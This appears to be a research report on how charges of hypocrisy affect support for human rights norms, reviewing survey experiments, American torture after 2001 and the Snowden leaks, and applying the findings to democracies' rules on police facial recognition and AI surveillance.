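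In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign groups of people to read different accounts of the same events and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups' answers must come from the accounts they read.

### When the accused country answers back

In May 2021 Belarus forced a Ryanair flight to land in Minsk and arrested a dissident who was on board. After the United States and the EU condemned this, Russia's foreign ministry compared the incident to one in 2013, when the Bolivian president's plane had to land in Vienna because of a false report that Edward Snowden was on it.

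*Appendix of Diplomacy of Whataboutism and U.S. Foreign Policy Attitudes* gives the full details of a test of whether answering criticism with a charge of hypocrisy sways Americans. Chow and Levin surveyed 2,452 US adults in August and September 2021. Each read two invented stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gives $60 million to an opposition candidate in France's presidential election. In the other, it holds refugees in overcrowded centres, amid reports of violence by guards, and plans to deport them. In both stories, the United States criticises the government and threatens to punish it. The researchers randomly varied whether the offender was Russia, Turkey or Germany, and which of five replies it gave.

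The table shows how each reply changed the share of people who approved of the US government's behaviour and the share who would support economic sanctions.

| Reply to the American criticism | Approval | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | Baseline | Baseline |
| Denial | No clear change | No clear change |
| Recent, similar American conduct: interference in 23 elections since 2000, or the treatment of migrants at the Mexican border | −18 points | −10 points |
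| Older, similar conduct: interference in 23 elections in 1946–59, or the internment of Japanese Americans and the return of Jewish refugees to Nazi Germany | −13 points | −9 points |
| Unrelated conduct: torture of terrorism suspects | −7 points | No significant change |

Replies from friendly and adversarial countries had about the same effect. Recent, similar examples cut approval by 21 points when Russia raised them and by 22 when Germany did. In the refugee story, however, approval barely moved when the reply came from Turkey, perhaps because many Americans already had views on Turkey's treatment of Syrian refugees. Approval fell among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

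The effect on support for sanctions was less consistent, with a statistically significant fall in only three of the six combinations of country and story. Each of these groups was fairly small, so some real effects may have gone undetected. It may also be that people who dislike their government's criticism still back its sanctions.

Approval fell from 60% to 35% among people who read the stories carefully, and only from 48% to 45% among those who did worse on the attention checks. Most people follow diplomatic exchanges less closely than paid survey respondents are asked to, so the effect outside a survey is probably smaller than 18 points.

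The stories also told readers that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the charge. Everyone who read about the American conduct also read an accusation of double standards, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the accusation from the effect of the facts. If the facts alone reduce support, a democracy could lose support as soon as a newspaper reports how its police use AI surveillance, whether or not a foreign government brings it up.

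### How much of the effect is lost credibility?

Chow and Levin asked people whether the American criticism reflected "a genuine US government commitment" to democracy or human rights. They estimate that weaker belief in this commitment accounts for about 32% of the fall in approval after a recent, similar example. Weaker belief that the United States was the best country to police others accounts for about 12%, and stronger belief that the two countries were morally equivalent accounts for about 5%.

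These figures come from mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that runs through some intermediate belief and a part that does not:

total effect = effect through credibility + remaining effect

The first part is the change in approval that would occur if the reply altered only people's belief in American sincerity, which Chow and Levin estimate at 5.3 percentage points.

The calculation requires a stronger assumption than the main experiment does. The experiment randomized which reply people read but not how sincere they thought the United States was, so the 32% is correct only if nothing else influences both that belief and approval once the analysis has accounted for the reply. Dislike of the president, for example, may lead someone both to doubt the government's motives and to disapprove of its criticism. The questionnaire also lists the approval question first, so some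 people may have expressed doubts about American sincerity to justify an answer they had already given.

Chow and Levin tested how much a hidden influence of this kind would change their estimates. The credibility result held up best, and the one for moral equivalence was fragile. The finding that credibility mattered more than the other two beliefs is therefore more reliable than the exact figure of 32%. People's own explanations were consistent with this finding. One person wrote "Pot calling the kettle black," and others called the criticism hypocritical.

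This is the best experimental evidence that double standards reduce a norm promoter's credibility. But it comes from the promoter's own public, whereas the theory is mainly about other governments.

### Official replies recovered little support

Governments rarely leave such charges unanswered. In January 2022 Chow and Levin surveyed another 3,200 Americans and also showed some of them a US response. Among those who saw no response, the results closely matched the first survey. Approval was 58% when the foreign government made no comment and 39% when it pointed to recent American conduct.

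| US response to the charge | Approval of US behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Dismisses the charge as a distraction | 42% |
| Claims better motives (elections) or cites a generous wider record (refugees) | 44% |
| Says it has reviewed or improved its own conduct | 46% |

Even the most successful response recovered only 7 of the 19 points. In the election story, no response made a statistically significant difference. In the refugee story, citing America's record of resettling refugees recovered 8 points, and saying that the government had investigated complaints and improved conditions recovered 11.

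The Munich Security Brief *Standard Deviation* (2024) describes a dilemma for Western governments. If they ignore charges of hypocrisy, cynicism about international rules will grow, but many fear that admitting their inconsistencies will help opponents of those rules. Chow and Levin's results suggest that admitting a problem does no worse than brushing it aside, at least with a domestic audience. However, their respondents had no evidence that the promised improvements were hollow. A minister who cites a new law on facial recognition may get less credit if the number of cameras is also growing.

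### Chinese readers and American racism

Foreign critics of the United States also speak to their own citizens, and that can have a different effect. In *Call Me By Your Name*, Gruffydd-Jones examined coverage of racial discrimination in the United States between 1979 and 2023 in the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's most authoritative newspaper. In the 28 days after American criticism of human rights in China, the newspaper ran almost twice as many such stories as at other times. The analysis controlled for the amount of *New York Times* coverage of race, so events in the United States do not easily explain the increase.

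General hostility between the two countries explains less. Stories about American racism also became more common after major diplomatic incidents, but that result fell just short of statistical significance, and a separate index of US–Chinese tension was unrelated to how common the stories were. The newspaper seems to use whataboutism mainly when Washington raises human rights.

Gruffydd-Jones then tested how this sort of news affects Chinese readers. In an online survey of 409 people in the summer of 2018, half read a neutral paragraph about minorities around the world, and the others read about discrimination against minorities in the United States. All of them said how much they agreed that discrimination should be illegal in China, that minorities should have preferential access to education, and that workplaces should provide discrimination training.

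Reading about the United States raised support for these policies by 0.14 on a four-point scale. It also raised people's rating of how serious discrimination was in China by 5 points out of 100, but this result could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.06).

A second study in 2019, with 974 people, was more convincing. It repeated the first design and added a group that read about discrimination in Iran. Among those who read about the United States:

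- support for minority rights rose by about 0.1 on the four-point scale
- the rating of discrimination in China rose by almost 7 points out of 100
- the share with a negative view of the United States rose from 59% to 69%
- the share reporting the highest level of patriotism rose from 66% to 75%

The Chinese government therefore gained from the news in one respect and lost in another. Gruffydd-Jones attributes the loss to salience, or how much an issue is on people's minds. Chinese censors restrict discussion of minority rights at home, so a story condemning American racism gives readers a rare reason to think about the subject and a rare signal from the state that discrimination is wrong.

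Editors at party newspapers may be aware of the risk. After stories about American racism, the *People's Daily* also wrote more about minority rights in China, nearly always favourably. (Gruffydd-Jones reports a 50% rise, though the averages given imply about a third.) Propaganda sometimes fails outright. In April 2022, during Shanghai's Covid lockdown, the authorities promoted a hashtag accusing the United States of having the world's largest human rights deficit. It received more than 580 million views in one night, as users took it over to criticise China's own restrictions.

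News of discrimination in Iran moved opinion in the same direction as similar news about the United States, but less strongly, and the difference between the two countries was not statistically significant. The effect may therefore have little to do with the United States promoting human rights, and more to do with reading about mistreated minorities in any country.

The attitude changes are also small, and some people may have given the answer that seemed most respectable. Gruffydd-Jones cites interviews from 2016 as a sign that the responses were more than superficial. The research team told 70 people in an eastern Chinese city about discrimination against women in the United States, and 26 then brought up women's rights in China unprompted. Only 15 said the information made the United States look hypocritical. But the interviewees lived in an affluent city, and the survey samples were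 more urban and educated than China as a whole and included very few people from minorities.

### Why governments keep criticising

Governments continue to criticize human rights violators abroad, even when this invites an embarrassing reply, partly because it makes them popular at home. *How Does Shaming Human Rights Violators Abroad Shape Attitudes at Home?* (Bassan-Nygate 2025) reports two experiments on Americans in 2022, with 1,200 and 3,000 people. Participants read about a foreign country that violated human rights, including by torture. Some read that the US government had condemned the country at the United Nations, and the others read that it had not. In every version the violations continued, so the criticism did not help the victims.

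In the first experiment, condemnation raised approval of the US government from 3.0 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale. It also raised the belief that the government respected human rights from 3.7 to 5.4, although participants had learned nothing about its conduct at home. The second experiment found smaller but still large gains of 1.4 and 1.0 points. These gains appeared even when the violator was an American ally.

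Criticising others may also make people slightly more tolerant of abuses by their own government. In the first experiment, opposition to torture in the United States fell from 5.8 to 5.6. Psychologists use the term moral licensing when a good deed makes people feel freer to accept a bad one. The second experiment gave weaker support because the fall was significant only after statistical adjustments and came mainly from people who read about a country that was not an ally.

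If the larger result holds for AI surveillance, a government could condemn Chinese facial recognition, gain a reputation for respecting privacy and leave its own police rules unchanged. There is much weaker evidence that its citizens would then object less to cameras at home. Torture and police camera vans are also so different that attitudes to one may not predict attitudes to the other.

### Persuading people in undecided states

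Public opinion matters most for international rules in countries that have not chosen a side. Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey about alleged Russian war crimes in Ukraine. Some read that the United States had accused Russia, others read that the International Criminal Court had, and a control group read no accusation.

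The American accusation backfired. People who read it were less likely than the control group to believe that Russia had committed war crimes and less willing to support sanctions. They also trusted the United States less as a source of information. The court's accusation raised trust in the court. Its effects on belief in the war crimes and support for sanctions were generally positive but often too small to distinguish from zero.

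A little probability theory shows how an accusation can make people think the accused is less likely to be guilty. Suppose someone puts the chance of guilt at *p*, and thinks the accuser would make the accusation with probability *a* if the country were guilty and *b* if it were innocent. After hearing the accusation, that person should put the chance of guilt at:

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

In a hypothetical example, a person thinks there is a 50% chance that a country is guilty. If the person believes a trusted court would accuse 80% of guilty countries and 20% of innocent ones, the court's accusation raises that estimate to 80%. If the person thinks a government mostly invents charges against its rivals, and would accuse 40% of guilty countries and 60% of innocent ones, the government's accusation lowers the estimate to 40%. Someone with the same view of the government who was already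 95% sure of the country's guilt would drop only to about 93%. Chaudoin and Lim likewise expect backlash to be greatest among people who distrust the accuser but do not already firmly disagree with it.

Chaudoin and Lim conclude that the United States would do better to speak through international organisations. That might also help democracies that want limits on AI surveillance, although the court's modest results suggest the benefit would be small.

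The experiment tested trust, and participants did not read about American war crimes or any other double standard. People may distrust Washington because of hypocrisy, past wars, trade disputes or sympathy for Russia. The result shows that a promoter with little credibility can do harm by speaking up, but it does not explain how the promoter lost that credibility.

Bassan-Nygate's *Champions and Pariahs* reports a better outcome for the critic. In the experiment, Americans read that one foreign government had criticised another over human rights. The criticism damaged the target's image, improved the critic's and slightly strengthened support for the norm. But Indians or South Africans may react differently, and the effects depended on the United States' relationship with the two countries.

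### Do officials react as the public does?

Diplomats know more than the public about other countries' conduct and may expect hypocrisy from everyone. Of these studies, *Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt, 2025) comes closest to testing diplomats. It compares about 2,800 US adults with 285 officials from foreign and defence ministries in nine countries, including India, Nigeria and Britain. Both groups read about a foreign government accused of invading a neighbour or of jailing its opponents, followed by one of several excuses.

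Members of the public were less willing to punish the government when it denied the facts, and less willing still when it claimed an exception, such as a terrorist threat. Attacking the rule itself had no statistically significant effect. A rebuttal from a UN expert body cancelled the effect of a denial but only part of the effect of a claimed exception.

The officials responded in broadly the same way. That makes it a little more likely that other survey results would also hold for officials, but Morse and Pratt did not test whataboutism. Only about 2% of the officials they contacted took part, and 56% of the sample were American. Claimed exceptions appeared to sway officials from richer Western countries but not those from the Global South, although the sample was too small to be confident of the difference.

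For AI surveillance, the success of claimed exceptions may matter more than whataboutism, because the Council of Europe treaty and the EU's AI Act both let governments invoke national-security exemptions.

### Why these results can all be true

The two American results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Bassan-Nygate compared criticising another country with staying silent, and found that criticism made the US government more popular when the foreign government never answered. Chow and Levin showed all their respondents American criticism and varied the foreign government's answer, and found that an answer could reduce support for the criticism. A government can therefore gain approval by criticising an abuser and then lose some of it when the abuser replies. The studies used different stories and scales, so their results do not show whether the government would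 still be more popular than if it had stayed silent.

The Chinese results differ because Gruffydd-Jones measured support for a norm as well as opinions of the country promoting it. A reader in Shanghai can believe both that the United States is hypocritical about minorities and that minorities deserve better treatment. The first belief makes the second more natural because, as Millar pointed out, people who accuse a country of hypocrisy endorse the principle they accuse it of breaking.

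Police use of facial recognition could have the same two effects. News that London police scan shoppers' faces might make Indonesians less willing to listen to British diplomats but more interested in limits on their own police. To capture both effects, an experiment would have to measure support for the norm as well as Britain's image.

### How far do the results apply to AI surveillance?

None of these experiments tested AI surveillance, diplomats' decisions or treaty votes, and no experiment on hypocrisy about facial recognition appears to have been published by late 2026. Gruffydd-Jones's respondents read about American discrimination that included heavy monitoring of Muslims, but this was one sentence among several, and its effect cannot be separated from that of the others.

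The results are hard to apply to AI surveillance, mainly because they concern racial discrimination, which people already agree is wrong. Gruffydd-Jones warns that the findings may not hold for weaker or more disputed norms, and limits on police cameras are both weaker and more disputed. The findings also depend on Chinese newspapers condemning the American conduct. If state media instead reported that London uses facial recognition sensibly, just as Beijing does, readers might conclude that the practice is normal.

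Public tolerance of surveillance could also weaken whataboutism. In a preliminary survey of 425 Americans, Chow and Levin found that 73% thought it acceptable for their government to spy on foreign governments and publics, compared with 63% for interfering in elections. In the Home Office's survey, most people in England and Wales accepted police use of live facial recognition. People who see nothing wrong with the cameras may dismiss a comparison with China, but they may also wonder why their government criticises China's cameras.

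The damage depends largely on how closely the critic's conduct seems to resemble what it criticizes. Unrelated misdeeds did little damage in Chow and Levin's experiment, and a camera van in Croydon differs greatly from the system that Xinjiang's police use to decide whom to detain. Hungary's plan to identify Pride marchers would give a foreign spokesperson a much closer comparison. Democracies can also point to their courts and regulators, but when American officials in the refugee story pointed to their wider record, they recovered only part of the lost approval.

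Opinions of the United States have also changed since 2022. CEIAS's *Poll* (2026) reports that many of the 85 countries surveyed in March and April 2026 had switched from preferring the United States to preferring China within three years. CEIAS attributes this more to worsening views of America than to enthusiasm for China. A new charge of hypocrisy might do less damage where people already expect hypocrisy, but American criticism might backfire in more places than before.

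All of these studies measured opinions soon after people read a short text. They do not show whether the change lasts a month or whether a minister would notice it.

### An experiment on facial recognition

Researchers could test the effect of hypocrisy charges directly with a survey experiment in undecided states such as India, Indonesia and Kenya. All participants would read a scenario, set a few years from now, in which Britain proposes an international rule requiring police to get a court's permission for each use of live facial recognition. What else each participant reads would be assigned at random.

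| Group | Additional information |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing about British police |
| B | British police scan shoppers with only a senior officer's approval |
| C | The same facts as B, and a Chinese spokesperson accuses Britain of double standards |
| D | British police scan shoppers, but always with a court's permission |

Comparing B with A would measure the effect of police practice. Comparing C with B would isolate the effect of the accusation, which Chow and Levin could not isolate. Comparing D with B would show whether a democracy can keep its cameras without losing support if it follows its own rule.

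People would then say whether their government should sign, whether their own police should accept the same limit and whether they thought Britain was sincere. The first two questions are about the norm, and the third is about Britain as its promoter. Researchers could also invite people to sign a petition, which takes more commitment than ticking a box, and repeat the questions a month later.

The groups would need to be large. If about half the people in a group support the rule, an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* requires roughly 3.92/*d*² people per group. Detecting a difference of 18 points, as in Chow and Levin's main result, would take only about 120 people per group. Detecting a difference of 5 points, which seems more realistic for a technical rule about cameras, would take almost 1,600 per group, or about 6,300 across the four groups. Chaudoin and Lim's survey was slightly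 larger than that.

Officials would be much harder to study. If researchers split 285 of them, the number in Morse and Pratt's sample, into just two groups, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 17 percentage points or more. A null result would therefore be weak evidence on whether British police practice loses Britain support in negotiations.

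## What happened to other norms after democracies broke them?

The United States tortured prisoners after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American and British agencies were intercepting communications on a huge scale. Neither scandal destroyed the norm at stake. Governments kept endorsing the ban on torture and the right to privacy, and some of the rules became more precise, but governments did not always act accordingly. Human rights deteriorated in autocracies that had helped the CIA, and several democracies passed laws allowing the kind of interception Snowden had exposed. Researchers have measured the effects of American torture much better than those of the Snowden leaks, and neither case involved police use of facial recognition.

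### How American lawyers redefined torture

In 1999 the US government told the UN's Committee against Torture that no exceptional circumstances could justify torture. Three years later its lawyers were writing secret memos that would allow it. *Breaking the Ban* (Schmidt and Sikkink 2019) identifies three arguments in the memos: that the Geneva Conventions did not apply to the war in Afghanistan, that the president could override the law, and that "torture" meant much less than the treaty suggests. Under the most notorious definition, physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as that of organ failure or a comparable injury.

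The Justice Department withdrew these memos in 2004, but torture continued in secret prisons until late 2007. Throughout, officials insisted that the United States did not torture.

Schmidt and Sikkink think the Bush administration was covertly attacking the validity of the torture ban while appearing to dispute only how it applied to terrorists. The ban allows no exceptions, so anyone who argues for one is rejecting part of the rule.

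The CIA held at least 119 prisoners and needed a lot of foreign help. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Globalizing Torture* lists 54 governments that took part. Forty of them helped actively, for example by kidnapping suspects, hosting secret prisons or torturing prisoners on the CIA's behalf. Most of the others only let CIA planes stop over.

### Human rights worsened among the CIA's autocratic partners

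*Partners in Crime* (Schmidt and Sikkink, 2018) found that human rights abuses did not increase worldwide after 2001, which is evidence that American torture did not weaken the norm everywhere. The study used scores for torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment in 168 countries between 1992 and 2011. One set of scores stayed flat, and another, which allows for human rights monitors becoming stricter over time, improved steadily.

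They then compared the active partners with everyone else. In 1998–2000 the two groups had not differed significantly in their human rights records, wealth, level of democracy, terrorist attacks or American military aid. To estimate what changed when a country joined the programme, they used an equation of this form:

Sᵢₜ = aᵢ + bₜ + ρSᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + δPᵢₜ + controls + error

Sᵢₜ is the human rights score of country *i* in year *t*, with higher scores meaning more respect for rights. aᵢ absorbs lasting differences between countries, and bₜ absorbs anything that affected all countries in that year. ρ measures how much of last year's score carries over. Pᵢₜ is 1 once the country has become a partner and 0 otherwise, so δ estimates how much partners' scores changed relative to those of other countries. δ was also estimated separately for the 28 autocratic and 12 democratic partners. Standard errors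 are in brackets.

| Human rights score | Autocratic partners | Democratic partners |
|---|---|---|
| All four abuses combined (0 to 8) | −0.290 (0.146) | −0.127 (0.129) |
| Disappearances (0 to 2) | −0.144 (0.060) | +0.038 (0.067) |
| Political imprisonment (0 to 2) | −0.119 (0.066) | −0.059 (0.049) |
| Combined score adjusted for stricter monitoring | −0.052 (0.023) | −0.002 (0.022) |

Autocratic partners did worse on every measure, although the result for political imprisonment was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall of 0.29 points is about what the same model predicts for a country that drops three or four points on a 21-point democracy scale. Because part of each year's score carries over into the next, the shortfall would grow over time.

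Schmidt and Sikkink conclude that democratic institutions protected the other partners. That is plausible, but the table supports it less firmly than it seems to. Judging by the standard errors, disappearances are the only outcome for which chance is unlikely to explain the difference between autocracies and democracies. With just 12 democratic partners, the study could easily have missed a moderate decline among them.

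These main results also do not isolate torture, but Schmidt and Sikkink's 2019 article plots each group's average torture score. Partners and other countries had similar scores before 2001, and the partners' record then worsened.

The two researchers suspect that governments learned by taking part. Kenya, which helped the CIA from 2003, had no reported disappearances in the five years before 2002. In 2007 it detained 85 refugees with suspected terrorist links and sent them to Somalia, which handed them over to Ethiopia. Their captors let none of them contact their families or the Red Cross, and tortured many. The CIA may also have given local agencies money and skills that made repression easier.

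Alternatively, worry about terrorism may have led governments both to help the CIA and to crack down at home. The model controls for the number of attacks but not for how threatened a government felt, and the researchers accept that they cannot prove causation.

Their comparison still matters for the debate about hypocrisy. By mid-2004, governments everywhere had seen the photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. If knowing about American double standards alone made governments more abusive, the decline should have reached far beyond the CIA's partners.

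### Governments defended the ban in public

Schmidt and Sikkink searched 251,287 American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks to find out how foreign officials reacted. European governments objected most, at first privately and with little success. Dutch officials raised Guantánamo at every bilateral discussion of human rights for a year, and worry about what would happen to prisoners helped delay the Dutch troop deployment to Afghanistan by almost two and a half years. The cables contain nothing classified as top secret and cover some countries much better than others, but they record conversations in which officials had less reason to posture.

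No government in the cables praised torture or said the ban no longer held. In 2014, the political scientist Vincent Keating likewise found no widespread support for the American position in governments' public statements.

Treaty records are consistent with this, with one exception. The Convention against Torture grew from just over 120 parties in 2000 to 162 in 2017. Twenty-six countries formally objected to reservations that seemed to undermine it, which governments had rarely done before. The exception is that ten of the forty or so new parties refused to let the treaty's committee investigate them, compared with five of the first 120. Governments that join a treaty late are often reluctant, so American conduct may have had little to do with these refusals.

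The committee itself became firmer about the ban. In a separate study, Lesch recounts that it found both Israel and the United States in breach over their interrogation methods, then issued a general comment reaffirming that the ban is absolute.

Many governments used American abuses as an excuse. Sudan borrowed the American idea of "illegal combatants", according to an EU official, and its president cited American behaviour when he refused to admit UN peacekeepers to Darfur. After a coup attempt in Comoros, ministers described their own treatment of detainees as "enhanced interrogation techniques", the CIA's phrase. In a 2007 UN debate, China, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba all denied that the United States had any standing to criticise them, but they did not challenge the rule itself. Schmidt and Sikkink think such governments gained cover for what they were already doing, and did not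 necessarily torture more.

European governments also resisted out of self-interest. Irish officials warned that if CIA planes carried prisoners through Shannon airport, Ireland itself might be violating the torture conventions. Court rulings justified their caution. An Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence in 2009 for kidnapping a man in Milan, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled against five European states that had helped the CIA. Principle alone had not kept several European governments out of the programme, and resistance was strongest where officials expected that a court might hold them responsible.

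### "Our own Abu Ghraibs"

Shadi Mokhtari, a human rights scholar who interviewed activists in Jordan and Yemen, argues in openDemocracy's *George Bush and the turn to human rights in the Arab world* that American abuses strengthened support for human rights among Arab publics. Before 2001, she writes, many Arabs saw human rights as a Western idea that Washington used for its own purposes. Abu Ghraib gave them a reason to claim those rights for themselves.

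Arab governments tolerated the protests because the target was the United States. Activists then made the same criticisms of their own governments. Mokhtari recalls in American University's *How Did 9/11 Change Human Rights Politics* that when officials denounced Guantánamo, activists asked about "our own Abu Ghraibs and Guantanamos". In Jordan, human rights groups gained access to the prisons for the first time, and the king eventually closed one of the most notorious, where the CIA had sent suspects.

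This resembles Gruffydd-Jones's finding that Chinese readers supported minority rights more after reading about American racism. But Mokhtari had no comparison group, and she accepts that people's own experience of oppression mattered more than anything the United States did.

Jordan and Yemen were also active CIA partners, and their torture scores were among those that worsened in 2006–07. People there may have been demanding an end to torture while their governments practised more of it. Those demands may also have affected the scores, which researchers compile from human rights reports. When campaigners enter a prison for the first time and describe what they find, a country can look worse without having changed. Schmidt and Sikkink doubt that publicity explains their results, because the jump came almost entirely from countries outside Europe while the best-known inquiry was about Europe.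 Local campaigning could still have had an effect.

### A privacy resolution that everyone could accept

Snowden's leaks angered American allies. The National Security Agency had intercepted the communications of Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, who cancelled a state visit to Washington. Brazil and Germany then proposed a UN resolution on privacy in the digital age.

Their draft included the claim that intercepting communications, "in particular massive surveillance", may violate human rights. The United States and its partners in the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, lobbied against this wording. The Associated Press's *UN advances Internet privacy resolution* (2013) reports the compromise, in which governments expressed deep concern about the "negative impact" that mass surveillance may have on human rights but did not call it a possible violation.

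According to a leaked memo discussed in Just Security's *The New US "Red Line"* (2013), American negotiators mainly wanted to remove any suggestion that a state must respect the privacy of foreigners abroad. Just Security compares this to the Bush administration's argument that the ban on cruel treatment did not protect foreigners overseas. The Americans did not get everything they wanted, since the final resolution asked the UN's human rights chief to report on both "domestic and extraterritorial surveillance". The General Assembly adopted it unanimously on 18 December 2013 (Lederer, *UN votes to protect privacy in digital age*, 2013).

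The digital-rights group EFF first described the draft UN resolution as "relatively undamaged", but later complained that the United States and its allies had weakened it. Both descriptions are fair, because the resolution lost its strongest sentence but kept the subject on the UN's agenda.

The next year's resolution was also weakened. Grigsby (2014) reports in *UN Committee Adopts Resolution on Right to Privacy in the Digital Age* that an early draft called for surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, but the adopted version required only a legal framework. Grigsby thinks the Five Eyes probably found the stricter language unacceptable. Human Rights Watch (2014) accused the United States of playing a "hypocritical game" by supporting privacy only after removing whatever might apply to its own interception. This is a clearer case of democracies weakening a rule to protect their own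 surveillance than anything in the negotiations over the Council of Europe's AI treaty, because the leaked memo records what the United States wanted.

The weakening did not last. In March 2017 the UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution without a vote under which any interference with privacy should meet the principles of legality, necessity and proportionality. The UN's privacy resolutions also gained co-sponsors. SBS's *UN moves to strengthen digital privacy* counted 65 for the 2014 resolution, none of them from the Five Eyes, and ARTICLE 19 reported a record 69 in December 2020. By then the resolutions also covered the risks of newer technologies.

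The number of supporters is weak evidence of how states behave. North Korea was among the sponsors in 2013, according to Common Dreams (2013), a progressive American news site, and Cuba and Russia joined in 2014. For these governments, a resolution aimed at American spying was an easy way to embarrass Washington.

### Did the leaks damage American internet freedom policy?

The United States made internet freedom a foreign policy goal in 2010 and funded tools that helped people evade censorship. An EFF campaigner told Common Dreams in 2013 that resisting the privacy resolution would harm the country's reputation as a champion of free expression.

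Some damage was visible after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance. That October, the organisations that coordinate the internet's technical systems said mass surveillance had undermined users' trust, and called for faster progress towards international control of the domain name system. Five months later the United States announced it would give up its oversight of the system, which it did in 2016. American officials had planned this since 1998, so the leaks probably affected the timing more than the decision.

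Congress kept funding the programme, providing about $50 million for 2014, and the Freedom Online Coalition gained members over the following decade. Neither fact suggests lasting harm to American influence, though a government could join the coalition and still take American advice less seriously. Nobody appears to have compared governments that learned they were targets of American surveillance with similar governments that did not.

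### European courts had more leverage

By early 2015 the leaks seemed to have achieved little. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Right to Privacy in the Digital Age* concluded that "little has changed despite all the activity". Its main exception was a 2014 order by President Obama that gave foreigners' data protections similar to those for Americans' data, though he did not present this as a duty under international law. American conduct improved somewhat, but the government still rejected the norm that Brazil and Germany were promoting.

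That October the EU's Court of Justice gave the US government a stronger reason to change by striking down Safe Harbour, the arrangement that thousands of companies used to transfer personal data to the United States. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, had complained that Facebook was sending his data to a country where intelligence agencies could search it. In 2020 the court struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, because American surveillance was not limited to what was strictly necessary and Europeans could not challenge it properly in court.

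President Biden responded in 2022 with an order that limited the interception of foreign communications to what was necessary and proportionate, a test missing from the 2014 UN text. He also created a special court to hear complaints. The European Commission approved transfers again in 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld that decision in 2025. A president can revoke an executive order, and outsiders can't easily check whether intelligence agencies now collect less. Still, the threat to commercial data flows led the United States to make a formal commitment that it had not made during two years of UN diplomacy.

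### Democracies legalised what Snowden exposed

Legislatures mostly responded by writing interception into law. In 2015 France authorised its intelligence agencies to run algorithms over internet and phone data to detect possible terrorists. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 gave the bulk collection of communications an explicit legal basis and required judges to approve the warrants. Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, but renewed the main law for intercepting foreigners' messages in 2018 and 2024.

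Germany, which had sponsored the UN resolution, passed a law in 2016 that let its foreign intelligence service intercept foreigners' communications abroad. Its Constitutional Court overturned parts of the law in 2020. The court held that German agencies must respect the rights of foreigners outside Germany, a principle that American negotiators had tried to keep out of the resolution.

Snowden's leaks do not explain all of these laws. France passed its law months after the *Charlie Hebdo* murders, and terrorism dominated the debate. Several of the laws also added judges or regulators to programmes that had operated with much less scrutiny, so they did not simply make things worse.

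In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's old system of bulk interception had violated the rights to privacy and free expression. It also held that a state may intercept communications in bulk with adequate safeguards at every stage. The norm is therefore more precise than it was in 2013, but more permissive than many campaigners wanted, since they had asked governments to stop mass surveillance.

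Authoritarian governments could also point to such rules. When Human Rights Watch and others criticised a Chinese counter-terrorism bill in 2015, a spokeswoman for China's parliament replied that Western governments had long made similar demands of technology companies. China passed the law that December. It would very probably have done so without the Western precedent, since the Council on Foreign Relations found no sign that authoritarian states had changed course because of Snowden's disclosures.

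### How far do these cases apply to AI surveillance?

The torture ban was well established when the United States broke it. More than 120 countries had ratified the UN Convention against Torture, and governments had agreed for decades that nothing could justify torture. Rights-based AI norms are much younger, and by October 2026 only the EU had ratified the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The torture ban's survival is therefore a poor guide to whether a new norm would survive similar violations.

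The treaty also bans torture whatever its purpose, so people only have to establish what an interrogator did. Police who scan faces on a high street may or may not be breaking the rules, depending on the watchlist, the law and what the scan achieved. This dependence on circumstances protects democracies from some charges of hypocrisy, but it also makes the surveillance norm easier to erode, because governments can gradually widen the list of acceptable purposes without admitting to a violation.

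Mass interception is the closer comparison to AI surveillance, since both involve collecting data about large numbers of people who have done nothing wrong. After mass interception was exposed in 2013, protests followed, and then laws with safeguards. Britain is moving the same way on facial recognition, having introduced the cameras before proposing a law on their use. If the comparison holds, the norm will most likely regulate the scanning of crowds without stopping it.

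Secrecy also matters. The United States lied about its use of torture, but by denying it, at least acknowledged that torture was unacceptable. London's police openly defend their use of AI surveillance. This should damage trust in Britain less than secrecy would, but it lets other governments adopt the practice just as openly, which they could not do with the CIA's secret prisons. No study of AI surveillance has measured either effect.

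Courts may again make governments careful. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated a man's rights by using facial recognition to find and arrest him after a peaceful solo protest on the Moscow metro. Russia had already left the Council of Europe and could ignore the judgment, but Britain, Italy and Sweden could not ignore a similar one as easily.

The torture findings also suggest studying direct cooperation between governments, as well as what foreign governments see on London's streets. Human rights worsened among governments that had worked with the CIA, so the closest parallel would be a democracy training or equipping an autocracy's police, or helping them identify suspects. Selling a camera system is a much weaker tie than running a secret prison together, and the buyer may never work with the seller's police. A researcher could test whether cooperation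 matters by comparing police forces that received such training with similar forces that bought the same software without it.

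## How do China and undecided states respond to democracies' rules on AI surveillance?

China has defended its cameras in Xinjiang by comparing them with American and British ones, but it more often answers criticism by appealing to sovereignty. Undecided states seldom mention democratic surveillance when they resist rights-based rules. Other causes, chiefly ties to China and crime at home, better explain their votes and purchases. Democracies' clearest influence is on legislation. Brazil's AI bill, for example, borrows the EU's exceptions for police and widens them.

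### How China defends its cameras

In October 2019, Britain read out a statement at the UN on behalf of 23 countries, criticising "mass surveillance disproportionately targeting ethnic Uighurs" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019). China could have pointed out that South Wales Police had been scanning crowds since 2017, but its foreign ministry spokesman, Geng Shuang, did not mention British cameras in the reply quoted by Business Standard (2019). He told Britain and the United States not to treat human rights as "an excuse to meddle" in other countries' affairs.

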